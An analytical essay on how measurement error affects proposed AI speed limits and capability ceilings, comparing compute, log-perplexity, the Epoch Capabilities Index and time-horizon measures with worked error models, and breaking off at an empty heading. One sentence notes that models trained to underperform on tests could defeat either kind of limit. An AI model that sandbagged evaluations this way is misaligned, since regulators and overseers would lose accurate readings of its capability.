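# Measurement error in AI speed limits and AI capability ceilings

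## Ceilings, speed limits and the quantities they would measure

Proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence mostly take one of two forms. A level limit, or ceiling, forbids AI systems that exceed a fixed value on some measure. A rate limit, or speed limit, restricts how much a measure may rise from one period to the next. The measure might be the amount of computation used to produce a model, or the model's score on a set of tests. Either must be measured, and the measurement will have some error.

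People who want such limits mostly want more time. AI companies increasingly use their own models to build better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could produce new models faster than people can study them. Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies, including his own, should slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

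Suppose the measure is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and the largest run so far took $10^{26}$. A level limit might forbid any run above $10^{27}$. A rate limit might forbid any run more than twice as large as the largest one a year before. The rate limit would allow runs of at most $2 \times 10^{26}$ after one year, $4 \times 10^{26}$ after two, $8 \times 10^{26}$ after three and $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ after four, which is above the level limit. Under the level limit, a developer could go straight to $10^{27}$ in the first year but could not go higher after that.

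Write $M_t$ for the value of the measure in period $t$. The level limit is

$$M_t \le L$$

and the rate limit is

$$M_{t+1} \le g \, M_t \quad \text{or} \quad M_{t+1} - M_t \le r,$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $g$ the largest permitted growth factor and $r$ the largest permitted step. Which version of the rate limit makes sense depends on the measure. A complete pause satisfies both definitions at once: the ceiling sits at today's value, and the permitted growth is zero.

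If a regulator raises a ceiling on a fixed timetable, or whenever developers meet a safety condition, the ceiling slows the pace of AI development. It is still a level limit, because the regulator compares each model with a stated number and so has to know the model's absolute value. Under a rate limit, the regulator compares each model with its predecessor.

### What goes into a model

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer actually uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An auditor can count it from the hardware: 10,000 chips, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations in ninety days. The auditor can also calculate it from the size of the model and its training data. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter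 (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens come to about the same total. The two counts come from separate records, so an auditor can check one against the other, and a developer can work out the second before the run begins.

This number leaves out how well the developer used the operations. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training recipes and ways to select data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields per unit of physical compute, relative to a reference method. To estimate it, researchers train models with both methods until they reach the same score, then compare the compute used. If the reference method needs $10^{25}$ operations and the new method needs $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, the new method has an efficiency of 4 relative to that reference.

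Effective compute combines the two:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{physical compute} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}.$$

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with $10^{25}$ operations and the reference method, and trains this year's with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and a method four times as efficient. Physical compute has tripled, but effective compute has risen twelvefold, to $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, the number of operations the reference method would have needed for this year's model. A rule that lets physical compute triple each year would permit the new model. If the rule applied to effective compute instead, it would limit the developer to $7.5 \times 10^{24}$ physical operations with the new method, fewer than last year's model took.

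*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of how fast self-improving AI could grow, similarly multiplies compute by computational efficiency to get the total labour that AI systems can put into research. It says that focusing on efficiency avoids the very awkward matter of how to measure intelligence. A regulator might like effective compute for the same reason, since both factors look like engineering quantities. For training, though, physical compute can be counted, but estimating efficiency requires judging when two models are equally capable, so effective compute still depends on a measure of capability.

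### What comes out

The remaining measures describe the trained model. Log-perplexity is the closest of them to the training process. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. To compute log-perplexity, the developer runs the model on held-out text, which was kept out of its training data, takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the results. If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token passage, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the log-perplexity is 0.77. Researchers also call this average cross-entropy loss. Lower is better, so a ceiling on capability corresponds to a minimum log-perplexity.

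The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from tests that people recognise as tests: mathematics problems, programming tasks, science questions. Any one benchmark, as the field calls a standard test set, is informative only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gets round this by fitting one capability score per model to results on many benchmarks together. Roughly, the fit has the form

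$$\text{expected result} = \sigma\big(a\,(C - D)\big),$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $a$ describes how sharply results on that benchmark rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. The fitting procedure looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the observed results. An old model and a new one can then have places on one scale even if they never took the same test, so long as models in between took some of both. A rate limit on the ECI would cap the number of points that a developer's best model may gain in a year.

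Time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, has a more tangible unit, human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs the model repeatedly on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself often needs far less time. A level limit might forbid models with a horizon beyond one working week, and a rate limit might forbid the horizon from more than doubling in a year.

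These measures become available at different times. A regulator can apply a limit on physical compute before training starts. A developer can watch log-perplexity fall during training and, in principle, stop at the limit. The ECI and the time horizon require a finished model and people who have learned to use it well, so a regulator who relies on them may discover a breach only once the forbidden system exists. But the later measures are closer to what people worry about than physical compute is.

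### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the United States government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement did not specify what form those tools should take. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, wrote that he did not know, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

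In August the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, made more definite suggestions. Its *How to pace the US frontier* has four options, which fit the two forms only loosely. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including internal ones. Another would require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to serving outside customers (70 per cent, say) and a further share to safety research with published results (perhaps 25 per cent), which leaves little for building stronger models. Government would measure capability, possibly with the ECI, and adjust the shares accordingly. This is fairly close in purpose to a rate limit, although the binding numbers apply to compute, an input, and measured capability is used only to adjust them.

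The group's third option caps the models that companies may use to automate AI research, either by age (about nine months) or by an ECI threshold. The ECI version is a level limit on use, so a company could own a stronger model but not use it for this purpose. The last option would require a company to keep its risk, measured by a weighted average of outside assessors' estimates, below a maximum such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group thinks this is probably the best regime if done well, because pace is only a proxy for risk. It also calls the assessments subjective and more exposed to a malicious or incompetent government, which is much of the reason measured limits on capability remain attractive.

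The clearest level limit came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements in a post on 22 November 2026. OpenAI disclosed its internal figures with the post. On the company's main evaluation set, GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be.

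The numbers look small for such differences. If the logarithms are natural, as is customary, the typical probability the model gives the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 37 per cent at 0.99 to 47 per cent at 0.76 and 50 per cent at 0.69. A limit on this scale would therefore have to work with differences in the second decimal place.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross a first limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. The proposal is therefore a ceiling with a condition for lifting it. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is his forecast of where new capabilities will appear, and he does not name it as the limit. He prefers log-perplexity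 to benchmarks because the tests that suited GPT-2 and GPT-3 had largely stopped being useful by the time of GPT-4, while developers have tracked prediction error throughout. That continuity matters for any long-lived rule. He also lists weaknesses of the measure, including that developers are difficult to compare when they use different evaluation text and different training data.

Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, put the idea in more general terms. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human intellectual ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman name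 perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds, but give no numbers. Their proposal is also a level limit, but unlike Pachocki's, it requires some measurement of people because the limit is relative to them. There is no obvious way to convert a model's skill at predicting OpenAI's evaluation text into a multiple of human ability.

On the same day, 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much stronger model to help improve the next one. It limits how quickly developers can repeat this cycle but not how much they gain each time, so it resembles the rate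 limit defined above but is not an exact instance of it. The legislation would also include a level rule, the fifth principle, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes as a power for the authorities to block the training or deployment of models that reach a given capability level without meeting that level's safety and security standards.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would set a permanent capability ceiling by outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). To apply such a law, a court or agency would need a way to tell whether a given system is superintelligent.

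### The appeal of measuring only change

These proposals talk about pace, but their numbers are for days of waiting, months of model age, shares of compute and points on the log-perplexity scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions a simple rate limit, a maximum gain in capability per month or year, in a list of possible restrictions that also includes enforced pauses at set capability levels. The rate limit deserves more attention because it seems to remove the hardest part of the measurement.

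To enforce a ceiling, a regulator has to know where a model stands on a scale that means the same thing for everyone, whereas a rate limit requires only the change between two readings. In the effective-compute example, this year's model had twelve times the effective compute of last year's. Switching to a reference method that is twice as efficient lowers the two models' efficiencies from 1 and 4 to 0.5 and 2. This halves their effective compute but leaves the ratio between them at twelve. Under a ceiling of $10^{26}$, however, this year's model breaks the rule with the original reference, at $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, and complies with the new one, at $6 \times 10^{25}$, unless the regulator also restates the ceiling.

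A rate limit also seems to remove the need for a common measure across developers. Each developer could test its old and new models on the same private text and report the difference, which would avoid the problem Pachocki raises about different evaluation sets. By this reasoning, a rate limit should be easier to measure than a level limit because it requires measuring only relative change. This argument concerns only honest measurement error, which would remain even if every company told the truth. A company that trained its models to underperform in tests could defeat either kind of limit.

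Whether the claim holds depends on three questions. If each developer measures its progress in its own way, does the same permitted increase mean the same gain in capability at every company, or does the regulator need a common measure? When each year's limit starts from last year's measurement, do the errors cancel or add up over a decade? If the estimate of algorithmic efficiency is wrong, how far can a developer exceed the intended capability under each form of limit before anyone notices?

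## How a measurement error becomes an error in the limit

A regulator can compare a limit only with a reading, and readings contain errors. Some errors shift a ceiling by their full size but don't affect a speed limit, while random scatter can distort a speed limit more than a ceiling. In the simplest case, with one developer, one period and one way of measuring, the question is how much capability the developer may actually have, or gain, when the regulator applies the limit to readings.

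### One error model for both limits

Write $M_t$ for the true value in period $t$ and $\hat M_t$ for the reading. Then

$$\hat M_t = (1+s)\,M_t + b + d\,t + e_t.$$

The offset $b$ is a constant amount added to every reading. If testers always get 3 points less out of a model than skilled users would, $b$ is −3. The scale error $s$ is a fixed fraction of the true quantity, so with $s = 0.1$ a true 10 reads as 11 and a true 20 as 22. The drift $d$ is the amount the error grows each period, for instance because a few more test questions leak into training data every year, and $t$ is the number of periods since the measure was last calibrated. The random error $e_t$ differs from one reading to the next, averages to zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$.

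Under a ceiling, a model passes if its reading is at most $L$. Solving for the true value gives

$$M_t \le \frac{L - b - d\,t - e_t}{1+s}.$$

Under a rate limit of $r$ per period, the regulator subtracts the old reading from the new one. The offset drops out, and the true gain can be at most

$$M_{t+1} - M_t \le \frac{r - d - (e_{t+1} - e_t)}{1+s}.$$

For small errors, the two limits therefore move by roughly these amounts:

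| Error | Shift in the ceiling | Shift in the permitted step |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | $b$ | none |
| Scale error | $s \times L$ | $s \times r$ |
| Drift | $d \times t$ | $d$ |
| Random error | one error | the difference of two errors |

To illustrate the sizes involved, suppose the ceiling on the ECI is 180, seven points above the highest score listed in Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro*, a page that compares that model with others. Suppose also that the rate limit is 7 points a year, half the 14 points a year by which Epoch AI says the best score has risen since September 2024. Because the index's zero is arbitrary, it makes more sense to measure the ceiling from GPT-5, which Epoch places at 150. This gives $L = 30$.

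Suppose the measure reads 10 per cent low, has an offset of −3 and drifts by −0.5 points a year, and the last calibration was two years ago. Ignoring random error, the ceiling then permits $(30 + 3 + 1)/0.9 = 37.8$ points, a true ECI of about 188. The rate limit permits $(7 + 0.5)/0.9 = 8.3$ points in the year. At the recent pace, developers would take nearly seven months to gain the extra 7.8 points under the ceiling and about five weeks to gain the extra 1.3 points under the rate limit, but the scale error and the drift would loosen the rate limit again the next year. If all the errors have the opposite sign, the ceiling stops developers at about 174 instead of 180, and the rate limit allows 5.9 points.

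### Which errors cancel

Subtracting the old reading from the new one removes an error that adds a constant amount to both, but not one that multiplies both by a constant factor. For a measure with a natural zero, such as physical compute, a regulator can instead divide the new reading by the old one and limit the growth factor $g$, which removes the constant factor but not the constant amount.

Suppose an auditor assumes that a developer's chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed when they really run at 44 per cent. Every count comes out too low by the same factor. A ceiling of $10^{27}$ operations then permits $1.1 \times 10^{27}$, but the growth factor is right. If the auditor instead overlooks a data centre that performs $10^{25}$ operations every year, a true rise from $3 \times 10^{25}$ to $6 \times 10^{25}$ looks like a rise from $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $5 \times 10^{25}$. A developer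 that exactly doubled its compute appears to have multiplied it by 2.5, and so to have broken a limit of 2. The regulator therefore has to know which kind of constant error is likely before choosing between a step and a factor. (On a logarithmic scale the two come to the same thing, because a constant factor becomes a constant amount.)

The ECI shows why differences in capability can be more reliable than levels. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty in the index's formula does not change its predictions, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. The data cannot determine the unit either, because halving all capabilities and difficulties and doubling all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both by convention, giving one benchmark a difficulty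 of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a score has no meaning in isolation.

If Epoch raised these two models' scores by 10 points each, to 140 and 160, a ceiling of 180 would become 10 points stricter, but a rate limit of 7 points a year would be as strict as before. If Epoch instead rescaled the scores to 130 and 160, every difference between scores would grow by half, and the regulator would have to change the rate limit to 10.5 points a year to keep it equally strict. A rate limit therefore needs the size of a point to stay the same, even though it doesn't need a meaningful zero.

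The same holds for log-perplexity. An offset of 0.02 would be a quarter of the distance from the 0.76 of OpenAI's recent model to 0.68, the far end of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. It would not affect a rule that caps how far log-perplexity may fall in a year.

But the offset cancels only if it is the same in both readings. Epoch fits all ECI scores together, so a model's score may shift when new results for other models arrive. GPT-5 Pro has a score of 150.29 in Epoch's September 2026 table and a rounded 151 on its own page. A regulator who subtracts a score recorded last year from one published this year adds any shift to the developer's apparent gain. Taking both scores from the same edition avoids this. Testers who learn to get more out of each new generation of models are a harder problem, because their improvement looks exactly like progress by the developer.

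### The cost of subtracting noisy readings

Random error does not cancel so neatly. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors in two successive readings. If both have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(e_{t+1} - e_t) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If the errors are independent, $\rho = 0$ and the difference has twice the variance of a single reading, or about 1.4 times its standard deviation. If $\rho = 1$, the errors are identical and cancel in the difference, as with a pure offset. The difference is more precise than a single reading only if $2(1-\rho) < 1$, which means $\rho > 1/2$.

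This condition compares only scatter, but the offset also adds error to a ceiling. The mean squared error of a single reading is $\sigma^2 + b^2$. If the offset is at least as large as $\sigma$, the difference between two readings has no more error than a single reading, even when successive errors are independent. The case for measuring change is therefore strong when offsets are large and scatter is small, but weak when careful calibration has already removed most of the offset.

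A difference is also usually a much smaller quantity than a level, so the same noise obscures more of it. Economists met this problem decades ago. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, a paper of 1986, studied records that follow the same firms over several years. Firms differ in lasting ways that distort comparisons between them, and these differences act like a separate offset for each firm. Subtracting one year's figures from the next removes them. But a firm's output in one year is usually close to its output in the year before, so subtraction also removes most of the real variation, while independent errors remain at double the variance. When a researcher uses such changes to estimate how strongly one quantity responds to another, the result shrinks towards zero:

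$$\text{estimated response} = \text{true response} \times \left(1 - \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\text{variance of the measured change}}\right).$$

Griliches and Hausman tried this with data on 1,242 American manufacturing firms from 1972 to 1977, estimating how employment responds to output. Their theory predicted a coefficient of 1. The estimate was 0.966 from levels, 0.480 from changes over one year and 0.731 from changes over the longest span in the data. The variance of output, after allowing for year and industry, was 2.265 in levels and 0.0246 in one-year changes.

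The "error" in this application came mostly from unexpected changes in output rather than bad record-keeping, because firms hire for the output they expect. But independent noise cannot be the whole explanation. One of Griliches and Hausman's estimates put the noise variance at 0.038. One-year changes should contain twice that, yet their total variance was only 0.0246. The drop from 0.966 to 0.480 therefore doesn't cleanly measure the loss from differencing, though the formula holds wherever its assumptions do. The formula also covers the favourable case, in which errors persist from year to year. If errors in a firm's recorded capital stock have a year-to-year correlation of 0.95, the noise variance in the difference falls from $2\sigma^2$ to $0.1\sigma^2$. Griliches and Hausman were wary of assuming such a correlation in economic data generally.

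A regulator who checks a speed limit has no response to estimate, but the relevant ratio is still that of the noise in the change to the size of the change. This ratio again depends on how much error successive readings share.

### How much error successive models share

An AI benchmark score has two main sources of random error: the benchmark contains only one selection of the questions it might have contained, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. When two models take the same test, the selection affects both, so an easy set of questions tends to raise both scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this by comparing the models question by question, which he calls a free reduction in variance. The random variation in answers is independent between the models, so it does not cancel.

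Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources across more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answered each question once, as is usual, the variance of the difference between two models was about equal to the variance of one model's score on many benchmarks. In the formula above, $2(1-\rho)$ is then about 1, so $\rho$ is about one half. This is near the break-even point, where a difference is as precise as a level.

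Better testing practice can detect much smaller differences between models. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. One score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of 6 points if they answer separate sets of questions and 4 if they answer the same set. If testers also run the models many times and average the results, the standard error of the difference falls to between 1 and 2 points, because averaging removes the luck of individual answers and leaves mostly the error that the models share. The smallest difference that the test can reliably detect falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

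The gain should be largest for models of similar ability, which tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Successive models under a speed limit should be close in ability, so the gain should be useful there. But a regulator gets this gain only while the same test is informative for both models. When the old benchmark becomes too easy and the regulator switches to a new one, the two scores no longer share the error that comes from the choice of questions, and the correlation may fall towards zero.

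The ECI is harder to assess because its errors come from a fit to many benchmarks. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.71, with a 90 per cent interval from 158.95 to 164.88. If the error is roughly normal, its standard deviation is about 1.8 points. GPT-5 has no interval, because Epoch fixes its score by definition. GPT-5.1, which scores very close to GPT-5, has an interval only 2.3 points wide, compared with 5.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Uncertainty in the size of the index's unit would produce this pattern, since its effect grows with distance from the fixed models. In that case, two neighbouring models near the frontier would share much of their error. Newer models may also have wider intervals just because they have fewer benchmark results. A regulator could estimate the error in the gain from one model to the next using the 500 resampled versions of the index that Epoch already works with.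 The spread of the gain across those versions would account for any error the two models share.

### How long to wait between readings

Suppose a regulator divides the limit of 7 points a year into 1.75 points a quarter, and assume for illustration that the errors in each reading are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The error in the difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. A developer growing at half the permitted rate gains 0.875 points a quarter, so an error of more than 0.875 points would push its measured gain over the limit. That is $0.875/1.41 = 0.62$ standard deviations, which a normal error exceeds about 27 per cent of the time. With four checks a year, this developer would appear to break the limit about once a year on average.

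Waiting longer helps because real growth accumulates, while the noise in the difference stays the same. Over a full year, the same developer gains 3.5 points and is 3.5 points (about 2.5 standard deviations) below the limit. The following table also shows a developer that grows at twice the permitted rate, roughly the frontier's current pace.

| Time between readings | Permitted gain | Developer at half the limit appears to break it | Developer at twice the limit appears to comply | Gain above the limit by the first check, at twice the limit |
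|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.75 points | 27% | 11% | 1.75 points |
| 6 months | 3.5 points | 11% | 0.7% | 3.5 points |
| 12 months | 7 points | 0.7% | less than 0.0001% | 7 points |

Longer gaps between checks make the measurement more precise but let a fast developer gain more before the regulator can act, as the last column shows. With yearly checks, the regulator can be almost certain that a fast developer broke the limit, but by then the developer has gained 14 points instead of 7. If AI systems began to speed up their own development, which is the situation speed limits are for, a year could be far too long to wait.

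These percentages depend heavily on the assumed error. If the standard deviation is 1.8 points and successive errors are still independent, the cautious developer's false alarm rate rises to 37 per cent for quarterly measurements and 8 per cent for annual ones. If the standard deviation is 1 point and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the quarterly rate falls to 2.5 per cent. Doubling the interval between measurements lowers the false alarm rate as much as halving the standard deviation. Halving the standard deviation by averaging alone would take four times as many independent readings.

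A longer interval can also weaken the correlation between errors, for instance if the regulator replaces some of the tests in the meantime. Griliches and Hausman found the same trade-off: longer differences keep more of the signal but may lose some of the cancellation of errors. If a developer grows at a steady rate, the gain between yearly readings is four times the gain between quarterly ones. If the correlation is 0.9 over a quarter and 0 over a year, the noise grows by a factor of 3.2, so yearly readings are still slightly better. If the quarterly correlation is 0.95 instead, the noise grows by a factor of 4.5, and quarterly readings are better.

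A partial remedy is to take a reading every quarter but compare it with the reading from a year earlier. Suppose a developer has been growing at half the limit and suddenly accelerates to twice the limit. After one quarter, its gain over the previous twelve months is 6.1 points, and there is a 27 per cent chance that it appears to break the 7-point limit. After two quarters, the gain is 8.75 points and the chance is 89 per cent, so the regulator catches most such accelerations within six months. A developer that stays at half the limit has a 0.7 per cent chance of a false alarm at each check. However, this method lets a developer use up the whole year's allowance in a few weeks, which a quarterly limit would forbid.

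Using more than two models could also speed up detection. Ho and colleagues simulated hundreds of models and tested whether their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress. With moderate noise, and if all models accelerated, it did so within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in up to 54 per cent under some conditions. Ho and colleagues therefore regard it as a way to flag developments for further investigation. With so many false alarms, a detection could justify an extra test but hardly a penalty.

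### Safety margins

A regulator can guard against measurement error by acting before the reading reaches the limit. Suppose the aim is that a model or step just over the true limit should pass at most 5 per cent of the time. For a normal error, this requires a margin of 1.645 standard deviations, on top of the largest offset, scale error and drift that the regulator thinks plausible:

$$\text{margin for a ceiling} = |s|\,L + |b| + |d|\,t + 1.645\,\sigma,$$

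$$\text{margin for a rate limit} = |s|\,r + |d| + 1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With the errors from the first example and independent random errors of 1 point, the ceiling needs a margin of $3 + 3 + 1 + 1.6 = 8.6$ points. To enforce a true limit of 180, the regulator would have to stop models at a reading of about 171, which would forbid the model that already has a score of 173. The yearly rate limit needs a margin of $0.7 + 0.5 + 2.3 = 3.5$ points, which is much smaller but still half of the permitted 7 points. The quarterly limit needs a margin of 2.6 points, more than the 1.75 points that the rule allows, so a developer would pass only if its measured capability had fallen by about 0.9 points, and no developer making progress could reliably do that.

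The margin for the ceiling lowers it by a fixed amount of capability, equal to about seven months of progress at the recent pace, and has to grow as drift accumulates unless someone recalibrates the measure. The margin for the rate limit instead takes away part of the allowance in every period.

A regulator who worries more about punishing companies that comply would put the margin on the other side and act only when the reading is clearly above the limit. Suppose the regulator wants a developer growing at exactly the permitted rate to be penalised at most 5 per cent of the time, counting random error alone. With quarterly readings, it could act only on a measured gain above 4.1 points, which a developer growing at twice the limit would exceed in about a third of quarters. With yearly readings, the threshold would be 9.3 points, and the same developer would exceed it more than 99.9 per cent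 of the time. With errors of this size, a quarterly limit is therefore either impossible to satisfy or easy to break, depending on which side of the limit the regulator puts the margin.

The regulator can turn this round and ask how long the interval must be for a tolerable margin. If the margin for random error may take up a fraction $f$ of the permitted gain, and $r$ is now the limit per year, the shortest suitable interval in years is

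$$T = \frac{1.645\,\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{f\,r}.$$

With a limit of 7 points a year, errors of 1 point and a margin of one third, measurements must be a year apart if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, a little under four months is enough. Giving successive models the same questions correlates the errors, so the regulator can respond faster and more precisely.

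Asking each question more than once also helps. In an example where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, Miller calculates that asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of a score by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half. No number of repetitions can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test. Testers need more questions to reduce that part.

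All these margins assume that the regulator knows $\sigma$, but standard calculations can understate it. Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller compared the usual standard error with one adjusted for this grouping, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was three times as large. If a regulator underestimated the total random error threefold, a margin meant to miss 5 per cent of borderline breaches would miss 29 per cent, under either a ceiling or a rate limit.

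## What kind of scale each limit needs

The calculations above treat a point as worth the same everywhere on the scale, so that a move from 150 to 157 on the ECI is as large a gain as a move from 173 to 180. A speed limit relies on this assumption and a ceiling does not. That difference supports an argument that speed limits are the harder of the two to measure:

1. A ceiling sorts systems into those above a reference point and those below it. For that, the regulator needs only a measure that puts systems in the right order, and one point in that order to serve as the limit.
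2. A rate limit permits the same step every year, wherever the frontier happens to be. It slows progress as intended only if equal steps on the measure are equal gains in capability.
3. Researchers have decent evidence that their measures put models in roughly the right order, but much less evidence that equal steps are equal gains.
4. A rate limit therefore demands more of the measure than a ceiling does, even though it ignores the absolute level.

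The psychologist S. S. Stevens named the two kinds of scale in 1946. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On geologists' hardness scale, each mineral scratches the ones below it, but the step from corundum (9) to diamond (10) is several times as large as the step from topaz (8) to corundum. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, also has equal steps.

Stevens's test was to ask which changes of scale leave the information intact. Let $f$ be any function that always increases. Then

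$$M \le L \quad \text{exactly when} \quad f(M) \le f(L),$$

so a regulator can stretch or squeeze the scale, restate the ceiling to match, and get the same verdict on every system. Differences survive only if $f$ is a straight line. Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 30, and someone squares the scores to get 100, 400 and 900. A ceiling of 25 becomes 625 and still forbids only the last model. But the two equal steps of 10 have become steps of 300 and 500, and no single limit on the new scale is equivalent to the old one.

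### Changing the step along the scale

A regulator can set a different step for each stretch of the scale, so that the permitted step shrinks as the frontier rises if points near the top are worth more. This works, but the regulator then has to know where on the scale the developer is, and the offset error that subtraction had removed comes back. Suppose the permitted step on the ECI shrinks by 0.3 points for every point the frontier rises, and the measure reads 3 points low. The developer is then allowed 0.9 points too much each year, which is still less than the 3 points by which the same offset would loosen a ceiling. The greater difficulty is that someone has to decide how much a point is worth in each stretch, which is the knowledge that was missing in the first place.

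The argument also makes ceilings look easier than they are. A ranking by capability is enough to apply a ceiling but not to choose one. If the ceiling is the level of an existing model, people can study that model and decide whether they accept it, but most of the limits under discussion in 2026 lie beyond any existing model. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that earlier capabilities would appear at the log-perplexities where they did.

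In any single year, a rate limit is also a ceiling, placed one step above a model that people can already examine. A regulator who reviews the step every year has to judge only what the next step might bring, while one who sets a distant ceiling has to judge the whole distance at once. Unequal steps are therefore a serious problem mainly for a rate limit that stays fixed for many years, or on a scale that bends sharply within one or two steps. (A complete pause needs only an order, because its permitted step is zero.)

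### Log-perplexity near its floor

Log-perplexity may bend that sharply. OpenAI measured it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that was kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. (Despite the headline, Pachocki proposes a ceiling.) Raschka (2026) emphasises in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with how good models seem in practice.

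From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, log-perplexity fell by 0.08, from about 0.99 to 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8, and another fall of 0.08 from the model at 0.76 would reach 0.68, the far end of Pachocki's window. A rate limit on log-perplexity would treat these two falls as equal, but Pachocki does not expect them to be equal advances. The loss on code has a floor above zero, because programmers make choices that nothing earlier in the file determines, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki writes that as models approach it, progress on the measure will appear to slow, but smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

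A standard approximation shows how much this could matter. Researchers often describe the loss $\ell$ as a floor $E$ plus a remainder that shrinks as a power of effective compute $C$:

$$\ell = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

A fall from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ then multiplies effective compute by

$$\left(\frac{\ell_1 - E}{\ell_2 - E}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

OpenAI has published neither $E$ nor $\alpha$ for its evaluation set, so the following comparison of the two falls of 0.08 uses $\alpha = 0.1$ purely for illustration.

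| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute, 0.99 to 0.91 | Growth in effective compute, 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 times | 6.8 times |
| 0.5 | 5.9 times | 40 times |
| 0.6 | 9.9 times | about 1,000 times |

The regulator could allow for the floor by limiting the fraction of the remaining distance to it that a developer may cover in a year. Suppose the regulator assumes a floor of 0.5 and permits a tenth of the remaining distance. From 0.76, that is a fall of 0.026, which is intended to allow 2.9-fold growth in effective compute. If the floor is really 0.6, the same fall allows 5.9-fold growth. The rule was supposed to need only differences, but an error in the floor, which is an absolute quantity, doubles the growth it permits.

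A ceiling can be enforced without knowing where the floor is. A model at 0.71 has not crossed a limit of 0.70, wherever the floor is. But an unknown floor makes the ceiling harder to choose, because going from 0.76 to 0.70 could be a modest advance or an enormous one.

### Progress that log-perplexity misses

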